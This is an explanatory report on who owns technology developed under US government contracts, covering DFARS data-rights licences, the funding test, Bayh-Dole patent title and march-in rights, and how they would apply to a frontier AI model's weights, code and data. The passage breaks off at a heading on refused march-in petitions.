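# Who owns technology that private firms develop under government contract, and who would own a frontier AI model built that way

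## What can be owned, and what does a government usually get?

When a government pays a private firm to develop technology, the firm usually owns what it creates and the government receives a licence, which is permission to use the result on stated terms. A government that wanted an advanced AI model for public purposes could likewise pay a frontier AI lab to build one. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The contract and the law behind it would determine who may run the finished model, copy it, change it or pass it to others. In the United States, these rights depend mostly on who paid for the development, what the firm had to deliver, and what the two sides agreed in writing.

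According to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), the creator of intellectual property is generally its sole owner and remains so throughout its dealings with the government, even when the government has "unlimited rights", the broadest of the standard licences. Ownership changes only through a formal transfer, which is rare. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) likewise says that contractors generally keep the copyright in software they write and deliver, unless they agree to assign it.

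### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent protects an invention, which may be a process, machine, product or material, or an improvement to one of these. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Law* (2022), the inventor must apply, show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and describe it well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. This process can take several years. The owner can then stop everyone else from making, using, selling or importing the invention. Most US patents expire 20 years after the application. An owner can lose a patent earlier by not paying maintenance fees, according to the law firm Brooks Kushman (2026), or because a challenger proves that the patent office should not have granted it.

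Copyright protects expression, such as books, pictures, music and computer code. It does not cover the ideas, systems or methods behind the expression, so a rival may write a different program that does the same job. Copyright begins without an application, when the author fixes the work in a lasting form such as a saved file, although an American owner must register it before suing. For an individual author, it lasts for life plus 70 years. For "works made for hire", which include what employees write in their jobs, the law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the term as 95 years from publication or 120 from creation.

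A trade secret is valuable information that others do not generally know and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep confidential, such as by restricting access or having staff sign confidentiality agreements. Source code and manufacturing processes are common examples. Protection needs no application and has no fixed term, but it is weaker than a patent while it lasts. The law forbids theft, hacking, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but it allows a competitor to work out the same information independently or by taking a product apart. Protection ends if the information becomes generally known, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Trade Secret Policy*.

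Within a single piece of software, copyright covers the text of the code, a patent may cover a method that the code carries out, and trade secret law covers whatever the firm has not published. The firm has to choose between patenting a method and keeping it secret, because it can no longer keep secret what it discloses in a patent application.

US government agreements group these rights differently. According to a guide for start-ups by the lawyer David Fletcher, they distinguish sharply between data and inventions. "Data rights" are the government's licence to use technical information and software. They cover copyright and trade secrets together, but not patents. Inventions made with federal money come under separate rules based on the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which usually let the contractor keep title and give the government a licence.

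### Title, a licence and a copy

Title is legal ownership, which includes the power to sell the technology, license it and stop others from using it. A licence allows its holder only the uses that the owner has agreed to. Possession means having a copy, such as drawings in a cabinet or a file on a server. The law treats these three as separate, though people often confuse them. Under *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, the federal copyright statute, owning a copyright is distinct from owning an object that embodies the work, so selling one does not transfer the other.

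In June 1967 the US Army took a licence to the technical drawings of the M16 rifle from its manufacturer, Colt. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Procurement of M4 Carbines* (1997), the government could use the drawings, or have other firms use them, to make weapons and repair parts in the United States for military use. Colt kept title. In 1985 Colt extended the licence to the M4 carbine, a shorter descendant of the M16. But in August 1996 the Army still had no complete copy of the M4's design, because the set of drawings was unfinished and not yet fit for use in a competition between manufacturers.

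The Navy ended up in the reverse position. It had a copy of the drawings for a version of the M4 but, in the view of the Department of Defense Inspector General, no permission to use them as it did. Army lawyers had once refused to give the Navy the M16 drawings for designing storage racks on ships, because racks were neither weapons nor parts. In January 1996, however, an Army engineer approved the release of the M4 drawings to a Navy centre that had asked to check whether accessories would fit. He did not mention the licence. That August the Navy sent the drawings to 21 companies in a call for bids on adapter kits for training ammunition. Both services denied any breach, and the Army argued that the licence allowed use for any governmental purpose, so its scope was still in dispute almost thirty years after it was signed. If the Army had bought Colt's copyright outright in 1967, it would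 have held title, but the purchase alone would not have given it the drawings.

Even officials confuse ownership with a license. In July 2009, when the Army gained the right to let other companies compete to make the M4, its project manager for soldier weapons told a reporter that "we will own it now". Colt replied in a rebuttal published in Defense Review that it was still the owner and that the government was a licensee bound by restrictions on use and disclosure. By then most of the relevant patents had long expired, according to Defense Industry Daily, and very little of the M4's original design had ever been patented. Colt's control over the design rested on the confidential drawings and the contract.

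Paying for a work does not necessarily give a government the right to copy it, either. The sculptor Frank Gaylord received $775,000 for the steel soldiers of the Korean War Veterans Memorial in Washington. The Postal Service later put a photograph of them on a stamp without asking him, and in *Gaylord v. United States* (2015) the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $540,000 for the stamps that collectors had bought and kept. A government can exceed its rights even more easily with software, since copies cost nothing to make. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US*, the US Navy installed a German company's program on more than 429,000 computers under a licence that allowed 20 simultaneous users. A court awarded the company $154,400, its estimate of what a suitable licence would have cost.

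### Old technology and new

Firms usually bring existing intellectual property to a government project. Lawyers therefore distinguish background intellectual property, which a party had before the contract or developed independently of it, from foreground intellectual property, which the work under the contract produces. A contractor may well own both, since the terms describe only where the property came from. But the government has a much stronger claim to broad rights over work it has paid for, so its rights depend heavily on which category a given piece falls into.

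The line between background and foreground is hard to draw because firms improve their old technology while they do the new work. Suppose a company brings a navigation program it has sold for years to a drone contract. Its engineers use government money to rewrite a tenth of the program so that it works without satellite signals, and the company then puts the new version into its commercial product as well. One contract clause in Law Insider's collection would make the rewritten tenth background, since it lets each party keep what it had before together with any improvements made during the project. UpCounsel's *Understanding Foreground IP and Ownership Rights* would make it foreground, since it treats the established technology as background and the refinements as foreground. These are drafting choices, not rules of law, and a contract that makes no choice leaves the matter to a later dispute.

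Counting improvements as either background or foreground can produce an unfair result. The Department of Defense worries about cases in which one party invests very little but benefits from the other's substantial investment. If every improvement counts as background, the government can pay for the part that made the product useful to it and get no more rights than any other customer. If the improvements count as foreground and nobody can separate them from the rest, a small contract may give the government a broad licence to ten years of private work.

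The department's preferred remedy is to build systems in modules, so that privately funded and publicly funded parts stay physically separate. Fletcher advises companies to plan budgets and work so that private background technology stays separate from award-funded development, and to record the source of funds in detail. This is sound advice for a firm, but it also means that the firm's own records will hold much of the evidence about who funded what.

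### The kinds of agreement

US agencies fund development through four main instruments. The government uses a procurement contract to buy goods or services for its own use. A grant supports work that serves some public purpose, such as university research, and the agency has little involvement in that work. A cooperative agreement resembles a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the ordinary rules for the other three. Congress has allowed certain agencies to use it, including the Department of Defense, which uses it for research, prototypes and the production that follows a prototype.

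The default terms depend on the type of agreement. Procurement contracts use standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation and, for defence, a supplement to it. These clauses set the government's data rights according to who funded the development. They also set a minimum, and defence officials need high-level approval to accept a licence below it. Outside procurement contracts, paying for development does not automatically give the Department of Defense data rights, so the agreement has to state them. Agreements called "other transactions" are exempt from the procurement rules on data, patents and copyright, but general intellectual property law still applies to them.

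That freedom lets a government that knows what it needs negotiate for rights that no standard clause would give it, but a government in a hurry can sign an agreement that gives it very little. An agency can also miss out on data rights when it moves from one instrument to another, because money spent under an other transaction does not count as government funding when the defence procurement rules are later applied to determine who paid for development. It could thus finance a whole prototype, buy the production version under an ordinary contract, and get no data rights from its earlier spending unless the first agreement had reserved them. The department also warns its negotiators against using a standard label such as "government purpose rights" with a changed definition, because the people who handle the data years later will assume the usual meaning.

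### What a frontier AI lab has

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. Training adjusts those numbers, using an enormous quantity of examples, until the answers are good. A lab that trains models has several kinds of asset.

- Model weights are the numbers themselves, as they stand when training ends. They determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the software to run them and enough computing power can use the model.
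- Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved along the way. Engineers return to them when a training run fails, and can also use one as the starting point for a different model.
- Training code is the software that feeds in the examples, spreads the calculation over thousands of chips and adjusts the weights.
- Training data includes text, images and computer code gathered from many sources, along with human ratings of answers and material that other models have generated. Much of it originates outside the lab.
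- Evaluation tools are the test questions, simulated tasks and scoring programs with which a lab measures what a model can do and whether it behaves safely.
- Know-how is practical knowledge: which settings work at large scale, which promising ideas failed, how to rescue a run that has gone wrong. Some of it is in internal notes and some only in the heads of staff. The Department of Defense counts technical know-how as a form of intellectual property, next to data, software and inventions.

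Labs carry most of this over from one model to the next. They constantly revise their code and evaluation tools, reuse old data in new training runs, and may start a new model from an existing checkpoint. A government that hired a lab today would be paying it to build on existing assets, many of which the lab would keep changing for other customers during the contract.

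## How do US contracts set the government's rights in data and software?

When a product combines old and new technology, US defence procurement rules set the government's rights in each component according to who paid to develop it. A contractor that paid for a component can still lose protection through errors in its paperwork.

Congress set the framework in sections 3771 to 3775 and 3781 to 3786 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The Department of Defense (DoD) implements it through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), a body of rules and standard clauses. For decades, DoD relied mainly on two clauses, 252.227-7013 for technical data and 252.227-7014 for software. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers, who award and manage contracts for the government, have had to use a single clause, 252.227-7989, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary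 Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. A class deviation is an order to use new text in place of the published regulation. Contracts signed earlier generally keep the clauses they contain.

"Technical data" means recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings, test reports and software manuals. "Computer software" means programs, source code, and the algorithms, formulae and design details that would let someone recreate a program, but not databases. Neither definition mentions model weights.

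### What each licence allows

Every standard licence is irrevocable, worldwide and royalty-free, and the contractor keeps all rights it has not granted. DoD defines four standard levels of government rights.

Unlimited rights let the government use, change, copy and disclose the material for any purpose, and authorise anyone else to do the same. An agency could publish the source code, or give it to one of the contractor's competitors to build into a commercial product.

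Government-purpose rights let the government use the material internally without restriction. It may also share the material with outsiders for government purposes, once they have accepted limits on use and disclosure. A government purpose is any activity in which the US government is a party. That includes competitive procurement, so an agency may give the code to a rival firm so that it can bid for the maintenance work. It also includes cooperative agreements with international defence organisations and transfers to foreign governments, subject to export controls. Only the contractor may exploit the code commercially until the government-purpose period ends, normally after five years, when the government gains unlimited rights.

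Limited rights apply to technical data. The government may use and copy the data internally, but it may not use them for manufacturing or show them to outsiders without the contractor's written permission. Exceptions cover emergency repairs, support contractors who help the government oversee a programme, and foreign governments that need certain data for evaluation or information. The recipient must keep the data confidential, and the government must notify the contractor.

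Restricted rights, the equivalent for software, are narrow. The government may run a program on one computer at a time, make backup copies, and modify the program for its own use. It may transfer the program to another agency if it destroys its own copies. It may let service contractors fix faults, combine the program with other programs, or respond to an urgent tactical situation, but it may not let them reverse engineer the code for any other purpose. The one-computer limit applies unless the contract provides otherwise, so an agency that wanted to run a program across thousands of processors would have to negotiate for that right.

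The parties may also agree on a special licence, but neither has to accept terms less favourable to it than the standard rights. The licence must give the government at least limited rights in data and restricted rights in software. Apart from the standard exceptions, officials may not require a company to give up rights in privately funded software to win the contract.

The government can also bargain for ownership. DoD's rules allow it to obtain an assignment of copyright in "special works", works that a contractor produces mainly for the government's own use. The current text has no standard clause for this, so the parties must write the terms themselves.

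### The funding test

The government gets unlimited rights in software that a contractor develops entirely with government funds, restricted rights in software developed entirely at private expense, and government-purpose rights in software developed with mixed funding. The same rules apply to technical data, except that limited rights replace restricted rights. For data about a physical item or process, the rights depend on who paid to develop the item or process, not who paid to prepare the document.

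Development can count as privately funded even when the government reimburses much of its cost. A contractor charges some costs directly to a contract and puts others, such as research it undertakes on its own initiative, into indirect cost pools, which cover expenses that benefit its business more generally. It then divides the pooled costs among its customers, including government agencies, which reimburse their share. The rules treat all the money in those pools as private. Suppose a firm spends $1 million from its research pool on a module, and its government contracts later reimburse $600,000 of that as overhead. The module still counts as developed exclusively at private expense, so the government gets only restricted rights. This rule encourages firms to do research without waiting for a contract, but it also means that a firm that sells almost entirely to the government can recover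 most of its costs from the government and still grant it only the narrowest licence.

A module has mixed funding if a firm pays for part of it privately and charges any of the rest directly to a government contract, whether the government's share is 5% or 95%. Overruns are the one exception. If a firm agrees to build a module for a fixed price of $4 million and spends $5 million finishing it, the extra million does not count as private investment.

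The test also depends on when development ends. A program counts as "developed" once it has run successfully on a computer and the firm has tested it enough to convince reasonable experts that it should work as intended. It need not be ready for sale. A firm that reaches that point before the contract starts can claim the program as private work. Government money spent on later improvements should then affect rights only in those improvements, if the firm can separate them from the original.

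Officials should therefore apply the test to the lowest practicable "segregable part" of the software, meaning the smallest component they can sensibly assess separately. DoD's example is a subroutine that performs a specific function. The rules do not define "practicable", and two engineers could easily disagree about where one function ends and another begins.

### A $10 million program

Suppose a contractor delivers a program that cost $10 million to develop and has three separable modules. On 1 January 2027, the contractor and the government signed the contract that required this development, and they left the standard terms unchanged.

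| Module | Cost | Who paid | Rights until 31 December 2031 | Rights from 1 January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million | The firm | Restricted | Restricted |
| B | $4 million | The government | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| C | $2 million | Both | Government-purpose | Unlimited |

The five years for module C begin when the parties sign the contract, not when the firm delivers the code. If the firm delivers in mid-2030, it has only 18 months of commercial exclusivity left. The period can start later if a later agreement creates the duty to develop the module. If the government had first ordered module C by exercising an option on 1 July 2028, the period would run until 30 June 2033.

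If nobody can separate the modules, however, the whole program has mixed funding, so the government gets government-purpose rights in all of it and unlimited rights in 2032. The firm has more at stake than the government. It permanently loses the protection it would have had for its $4 million module, while the government has to wait five years for full rights in the module it paid for.

### Rights that do not depend on funding

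The government gets unlimited rights in some material even if the contractor paid for everything:

- studies, analyses and test data that the contract specifically required;
- "form, fit and function" data, which describe an item's size, interfaces and performance well enough for someone to identify a substitute;
- data necessary for installation, operation, maintenance or training, but not detailed manufacturing or process data;
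- software manuals and other documentation that the contract requires the firm to deliver;
- corrections or changes to data or software that the government supplied;
- material that is public, or that the contractor has already released without restrictions;
- material in which the government already has unlimited rights, or on which earlier restrictions have expired.

These exceptions cover less software than they seem to. The exception for operation and maintenance applies to technical data, which by definition excludes software. An agency may therefore publish the manual for a privately funded program and still have no right to share the source code, even if the agency cannot maintain the program without that code.

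The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most government contract disputes, applied a similar exception for commercial products in *FlightSafety International v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025). A subcontractor had put proprietary markings on privately funded technical data for Air Force training equipment, and the court upheld the Air Force's challenge to those markings. It held that the government had unrestricted rights in data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, and that private funding did not entitle the firm to use markings that contradicted those rights.

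### How contractors keep or lose their rights

Before the award, each bidder must submit a list of the data and software it intends to deliver with restrictions. For each restriction, the bidder gives the reason, usually private funding, and the level of rights it claims. The list must include items from subcontractors and suppliers. A bidder that leaves out the list gets a chance to submit it, but cannot win the contract without it. Officials may consider the restrictions when they compare bids.

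A contractor can add to the list later if it has new information or left something out by accident, unless the omission would have materially affected the choice of winner. This limit stops a firm from winning the contract by offering broad rights and then withdrawing the offer. The list records only the firm's claims, and the government can still dispute them after attaching the list to the contract.

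The contractor must then label whatever it delivers. Each standard licence below unlimited rights has its own prescribed wording. If an item arrives without a label, the government may presume that it has unlimited rights in it. The contractor has six months to ask for permission to add the label at its own expense, and must show that the omission was accidental and the restriction is justified. It has no claim against the government for disclosing the material before the label is added. Contracting officers should refuse permission if the material has already gone outside the government without restrictions.

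*Boeing v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020) concerned a notice that Boeing put on data about the F-15 fighter. Boeing had given the Air Force unlimited rights in the data, so it could not restrict what the Air Force did with them, but it still owned them. The notice warned other parties not to use the data without permission from Boeing or the government. The Air Force rejected it because it was not one of the authorised labels. The Federal Circuit ruled that the clause limits only markings that restrict the government's own rights, and it sent the case back for a decision on whether Boeing's notice did so.

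The ruling gives some practical value to the title a contractor keeps after granting unlimited rights. It also creates a risk that cautious government officials will treat an unfamiliar warning as a restriction and stop sharing data they are free to share. The 2026 clause keeps the wording the court relied on, "restrictions on the Government's rights", but DoD's instructions to contracting officers treat every label outside the authorised list as improper.

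Contractors must also follow written procedures for labelling and keep records that justify each restriction, which they will need if the government challenges it. A contracting officer must have reasonable grounds for a challenge, and wanting broader rights is not enough. The contractor has 60 days to respond, unless the officer allows more time. If it does not respond, the officer rules against it. The contractor can appeal, and the government must normally respect the restriction in the meantime. The government generally has six years from final payment or delivery, whichever is later, to challenge a restriction. There is no deadline if the contractor claimed the restriction fraudulently or if the material is publicly available without restrictions.

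For commercial products, however, officials must presume that the firm developed them privately, and they need evidence to the contrary before they can issue a challenge. They cannot win the challenge simply because the firm fails to reply.

### Delivery and later orders

To get a copy of data or software as well as a licence to it, an agency has to list it in the contract as something the firm must deliver, with a schedule and, where practicable, a separate price. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* advises contractors to match each item on the delivery list with the licence that will cover it. An agency that did the same would see where it had negotiated a licence to something it had not ordered. The government can withhold up to 10% of the contract price if technical data arrive incomplete or defective.

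An agency that does not yet know what it will need can include a "deferred ordering" clause. The clause lets it order data or software generated under the contract, meaning first created in performing it, until three years after the agency accepts the other goods or the contract is terminated, whichever is later. In the $10 million example, the agency could order the source code of modules B and C, but not of module A if the firm had written that module before the contract began.

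Another clause, DFARS's *Deferred Delivery of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988), lets an agency name an item in the contract and require its delivery at any time up to two years after acceptance or termination. It can therefore also cover technology the firm developed privately before the contract. DoD's 2026 instructions provide for deferred ordering but no longer for deferred delivery, so an agency that wants a later option on a firm's existing technology should write one into the contract.

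### Commercial software

The standard data-rights licences do not apply to commercial software. DFARS's *Subpart 227.72* requires agencies to buy it on the terms the vendor customarily offers the public, unless those terms conflict with federal procurement law or do not meet the agency's needs. The government gets only the rights in the vendor's licence and must negotiate for any others, such as access to source code or permission to run the program on a classified network.

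Software can count as commercial before anyone has bought it. The definition covers software developed or regularly used for non-government purposes that the vendor has sold, leased, licensed or offered to the public. It also covers software that will be on sale by the delivery date, or that would meet the contract's requirements after minor modifications. The definition depends on the software's market, regardless of who paid for its development. A firm developing a product for both government and private customers therefore has a strong incentive to call it commercial, because the government would then get no automatic licence by helping to fund it. An agency that is helping to pay for such a product should settle its rights before agreeing that the product is commercial.

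### Civilian contracts and small businesses

Civilian agencies use a different clause, 52.227-14 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It gives the government unlimited rights in data, including software, that the contractor first produces in performing the contract. The clause has no intermediate level of rights for mixed funding and no five-year wait. If a civilian agency had ordered the $10 million program, and the firm had written modules B and C under the contract, the agency would normally have unlimited rights in both from the start.

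The civilian clause protects older private technology more. Unless the contract includes optional wording that requires delivery, a firm may withhold privately developed software that qualifies for protection and supply form, fit and function data instead. However, the firm usually needs permission to claim copyright in software first produced under the contract, which a defence contractor does not. If technical data carries unauthorised markings, an agency may return the data or ignore the markings, but it must first let the contractor justify them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process for Contractors' Proprietary Information*.

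Small firms get much stronger protection under two federal research programmes, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer. For 20 years after the award, the government has only limited rights in most of the data and restricted rights in most of the software, even if it paid the whole cost. It then gets government-purpose rights, which never become unlimited rights. DoD began using the 20-year period in 2020, and the permanent rule dates from 17 January 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final DoD Rule Codifies 20-Year SBIR Data Protection Period*.

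If module B had come from a small-business award on 1 January 2027, the government would have had restricted rights in it until 2047 instead of immediate unlimited rights. The protection extends to later contracts that build on the original research, even when an ordinary defence budget funds them. An agency may negotiate for broader rights only after the award, and it may not make the award conditional on the firm's willingness to negotiate. The government could therefore depend on a small supplier's software in a large project for two decades without the right to share it freely.

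### What the 2025–2026 overhaul changed

In 2025 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's procurement rules, to keep only what was required by law or essential to sound purchasing. The council responsible for the FAR posted new model text for Part 27, which covers patents, data and copyright, on 11 September 2025, according to its notice *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). The law firm PilieroMazza describes most of the changes to Part 27 as plainer language and simpler procedure. The new text removed clause 52.227-19, which had set out the government's rights in commercial software, according to a list from OPM, the government's personnel agency.

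The defence rewrite reorganised more of the text but kept the main principles. It keeps the rights levels and the five-year period, and its funding definitions match those in the August 2025 software clause, DFARS's *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025). But it drops several smaller protections. For example, under the earlier rule, DFARS's *227.7203-5 Government rights*, officials were to negotiate a longer exclusive period if five years was too short for a firm to commercialise its software. The new text only makes the period negotiable.

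The old software clause also preserved the government's rights in any unchanged code that a contractor later reused in a derivative program. The new clause has no such paragraph, but it has a more general rule that the government's existing rights continue when a firm delivers the same material again. That rule may often lead to the same result, but an explicit term would be safer for software that developers constantly revise and reuse.

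The new clause also has drafting errors. Its label for restricted software still refers to 252.227-7014, the clause that the new one replaced. Its paragraph on government-purpose rights covers software "related to items, components, or processes" with mixed funding, while the instructions to officials refer directly to software with mixed funding. The intention is clear enough, but a firm in a dispute over module C might try to exploit the difference.

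These texts are still interim. DoD's deviation applies until the department withdraws it or makes it a regular rule. PilieroMazza's *Warfighting at Warp Speed* reports that DoD planned to take public comments on its permanent rules during 2026. Formal rulemaking for civilian agencies began on 23 June 2026 with proposals for 20 parts of the FAR, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Part 27 does not appear in the list of those proposals published by the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy (2026).

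### Other transactions

None of these clauses automatically applies to other transactions. Section 4021 of Title 10 authorizes DoD to use these agreements for research, and section 4022 does so for prototypes.

Section 4022 limits when DoD can use a prototype agreement. A project qualifies, for example, if a "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant part in it or if private parties pay at least a third of the cost. A nontraditional contractor is generally a firm that has not recently worked under the government's full cost accounting standards, so a large technology company can be one. If DoD chose the firm through a competition and the prototype succeeds, it can award the firm the production work without another competition. The government's bargaining power is therefore greatest before it chooses the firm, when several companies may still want the work.

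The parties to either kind of agreement can copy the DFARS levels, change them or invent their own, and they need not give the government the usual minimum of limited or restricted rights. For the $10 million program, an agreement could give the government a ten-year licence to all three modules, ownership of module B, or only access to the program on the firm's servers. If the agreement has no terms on data rights, the government would have to argue that the firm had implicitly given it permission, and a court might well limit that permission to the use the two sides had in mind when they signed.

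## Who owns federally funded inventions, and when can the government march in?

A federal contract to develop a better way to train AI models may produce an invention as well as code. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 usually lets the contractor keep title to the invention, even if the government paid for all of the work. In return, the government gets a free licence to use the invention for its own purposes and "march-in rights", the power to require the owner to license it to others.

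### Why Congress let contractors keep title

Before 1980, agencies followed different patent policies, and many kept title to the inventions they funded. They generally offered non-exclusive licences, which few companies wanted, because a firm that spent heavily on turning an invention into a product could not stop rivals from using the same invention. Supporters of reform often said that industry had licensed fewer than 5% of about 28,000 government-owned patents. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg argued in 1996 that this figure was misleading, because many of those patents covered inventions that defence contractors could have owned but had turned down.

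Congress decided that private owners would do more than the government to bring inventions to market. But the Bayh-Dole Act's stated aims also include protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use", and most disputes over march-in are about how much weight that aim deserves.

### What counts as a subject invention

The government's rights apply only to a "subject invention". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, this is an invention that a contractor conceives, or first actually reduces to practice, in work under a federal contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Conception means forming a complete idea of the invention. Actual reduction to practice means building it or carrying it out and showing that it works.

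An idea that a firm had before a contract can therefore still become a subject invention. Suppose a lab conceives a new training method in 2026 at its own expense and files a patent application, but first runs the method in 2027 under a government contract. Filing the application does not count as actual reduction to practice, so the government gets rights in the method. If the lab had tested the method successfully before the contract work began, the government would have no rights in it.

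The mixed-funding rule for data has no equivalent for inventions. The Act covers work that the government funds "in whole or in part", and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms*, keeping separate accounts for private and public money does not determine whether the Act covers an invention. A firm that pays 90% of a project's cost still owes the government the full set of rights in an invention made in performing the project.

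The firm can, however, run a separate private project on a closely related subject, even at the same time, and use new knowledge from the government project in it. Inventions from the private project stay outside the Act if that project falls outside the planned and committed activities of the government project and does not diminish or distract from them. For example, a lab could study the stability of large training runs for an agency while another of its teams applied the findings to a commercial chatbot. The lab would find it much harder to prove that the projects were separate if the same engineers did both jobs on the same code.

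### Disclosure, election and loss of title

To keep title, the contractor must report each subject invention to the agency within a reasonable time after its patent staff learn of it. The standard clause sets this at two months from the inventor's written report. The contractor then has up to two years to elect, in writing, to keep title. After that it must file for a patent, normally within a year, and state in the application that the government supported the work and has rights in the invention. The agency may also ask for regular reports on how the owner is using the invention.

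Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, the government may take title if the contractor fails to disclose the invention, elect title or file for a patent on time. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), the Federal Circuit upheld the Army's decision to take title to an invention for protective masks that the contractor, a small firm, had already patented. The firm had described the invention piecemeal in progress reports and drawings instead of on the required form.

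Because of these duties, a lab that prefers secrecy to patents cannot keep a subject invention to itself. It has to give the agency a technical description, and if it declines to patent the invention, the agency may take title and apply for a patent. The agency can keep the description confidential for a reasonable time while the lab or the agency files a patent application.

### What the government's licence allows

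The government's licence is non-exclusive, irrevocable, worldwide and royalty-free. The government may use the invention itself or have others use it on its behalf, so an agency could hire a lab's competitor to train a government model with the lab's patented method. The competitor could not use the method for its private customers. This provision also gives the agency no licence to the contractor's older patents, even if nobody can use the new invention without them.

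The government cannot transfer its licence, so a treaty partner would have no automatic right to the invention. But the Act lets an agency write extra rights into the funding agreement, including rights to foreign patents, when the United States needs them to meet its obligations under an international agreement. An international project would have to settle these rights before the work began.

The Act also limits the government's power to make small firms and nonprofits license their background inventions. The agency head must personally approve any contract term that allows this and justify it in writing. Before using the term, the agency head must offer a hearing and then find that others need the background invention to use the contract's results. Large firms lack this statutory protection.

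### Large firms and their employees

Congress wrote the Act for universities, other nonprofits and small businesses. In a February 1983 memorandum, President Reagan told agencies to apply the same policy to large firms as far as the law allowed. He repeated the instruction in Executive Order 12591 in 1987. The regulations now define "contractor" to include businesses of any size.

A large AI company's right to keep title is therefore less secure than a university's, because it depends on presidential policy and the terms of the contract. A later president could probably change the policy for new contracts without going to Congress. The government's licence and march-in rights have a firmer basis, because section 210(c) of the Act requires every funding agreement, including those with large firms, to contain them.

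The Act also does not give a contractor title to its employees' inventions. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court considered who owned a method of measuring HIV in blood that was developed partly with federal money. A Stanford researcher had signed a promise to assign his inventions to the university in future. He later signed an agreement with a company, Cetus, that assigned them immediately, and Roche acquired Cetus's rights. Stanford argued that the Act had given it title automatically. The court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that an invention belongs first to its inventor and that the Act only lets a contractor keep what it has already obtained from that person.

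Since 2018 the standard clause has required a contractor to have its technical staff assign subject inventions to it in writing. A lab whose researchers hold university posts or come from competitors would need to check what agreements those researchers have already signed.

### When the government starts with title

By default, the government owns inventions that large firms make under Department of Energy and NASA contracts. Section 5908 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code gives the United States title to inventions made under non-nuclear Energy Department contracts unless the department waives it. A separate statute covers atomic energy. Bayh-Dole overrides these laws only for small firms and nonprofits.

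The Energy Department can grant a waiver before the contract begins or after the firm invents something. One factor it considers is whether it needs to give up title to get the firm to take part. A frontier lab with plenty of private money would have a strong argument that it does. The rule matters for AI because the department runs the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for using AI in science. The mission's agreements contain their own patent terms.

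Section 20135 of Title 51 gives the government title to inventions made under a NASA contract if the agency's head finds that they are sufficiently connected to the work. NASA may waive title when that serves the country's interests. When it waives title, it keeps a licence, which can extend to foreign governments under a treaty. *March-in and waiver revocation procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes firms with waivers subject to march-in.

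Other agencies can restrict or remove a contractor's right to title in particular cases:

- In "exceptional circumstances", an agency may decide that different terms would better serve the Act's aims. It must explain why in writing, and the contractor can appeal. If national security is the reason, the contractor regains the right to elect title to any invention that the government does not classify or otherwise restrict within six months of the report.
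- An intelligence authority may do so to protect the security of foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work.
- The Energy Department may do so for inventions from its naval nuclear propulsion and weapons programmes at government-owned sites that contractors run. The exception covers work under those programmes, not every contract with a weapons laboratory.
- An agency may do so when the contractor has no place of business in the United States or is under a foreign government's control.

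The exceptional-circumstances power is the most flexible of these. In 2021 the Energy Department used it to impose broader US manufacturing requirements across its science and energy programmes. An agency funding a frontier model could try to use it to take title to the most sensitive inventions, but it would have to show how this served a law meant mainly to promote private commercialisation.

Other transactions may fall outside the Act because its definition of a funding agreement covers only contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The parties can copy the usual patent terms, give the government title, or leave it without a licence or march-in rights. The Energy Department's law on other transactions also exempts them from section 5908, so the government has no automatic claim to title.

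### The grounds and procedure for march-in

Only the agency that funded a subject invention can march in. It can require the owner or an exclusive licensee to license the invention to a suitable applicant on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. It can limit the licence to one field, such as medical uses. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* allow this on four grounds:

- The owner has not taken, and is not expected to take within a reasonable time, effective steps towards "practical application" of the invention.
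- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not reasonably meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise and the agency did not waive it.

Practical application means that people are using the invention and that the public can get its benefits "on reasonable terms". Campaigners for cheaper drugs argue that an excessive price is not a reasonable term. Their opponents say the owner meets the test by putting a product on the market.

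Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of march-in rights*, the process begins with an informal consultation. The agency must tell the contractor about its concern and allow 30 days for a response. After the consultation, the agency has 120 days to start formal proceedings or drop the matter. A formal notice must state the facts and the field of use, and the contractor then has 30 days to object. If the objection raises a real dispute about the facts, an official investigates, and the contractor may bring lawyers and question the government's witnesses. Both sides get 30 days to comment on the findings, and the agency head has 90 days to decide. These deadlines can add up to 300 days, not counting the investigation or oral argument.

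The owner can then appeal to the Court of Federal Claims within 60 days. By statute, the appeal suspends the decision only if the agency relied on practical application or public use, but the current regulation suspends every unfavourable decision until the appeals are over. An agency facing an urgent safety problem would therefore have to wait, although Congress did not require it to.

### The petitions that agencies refused

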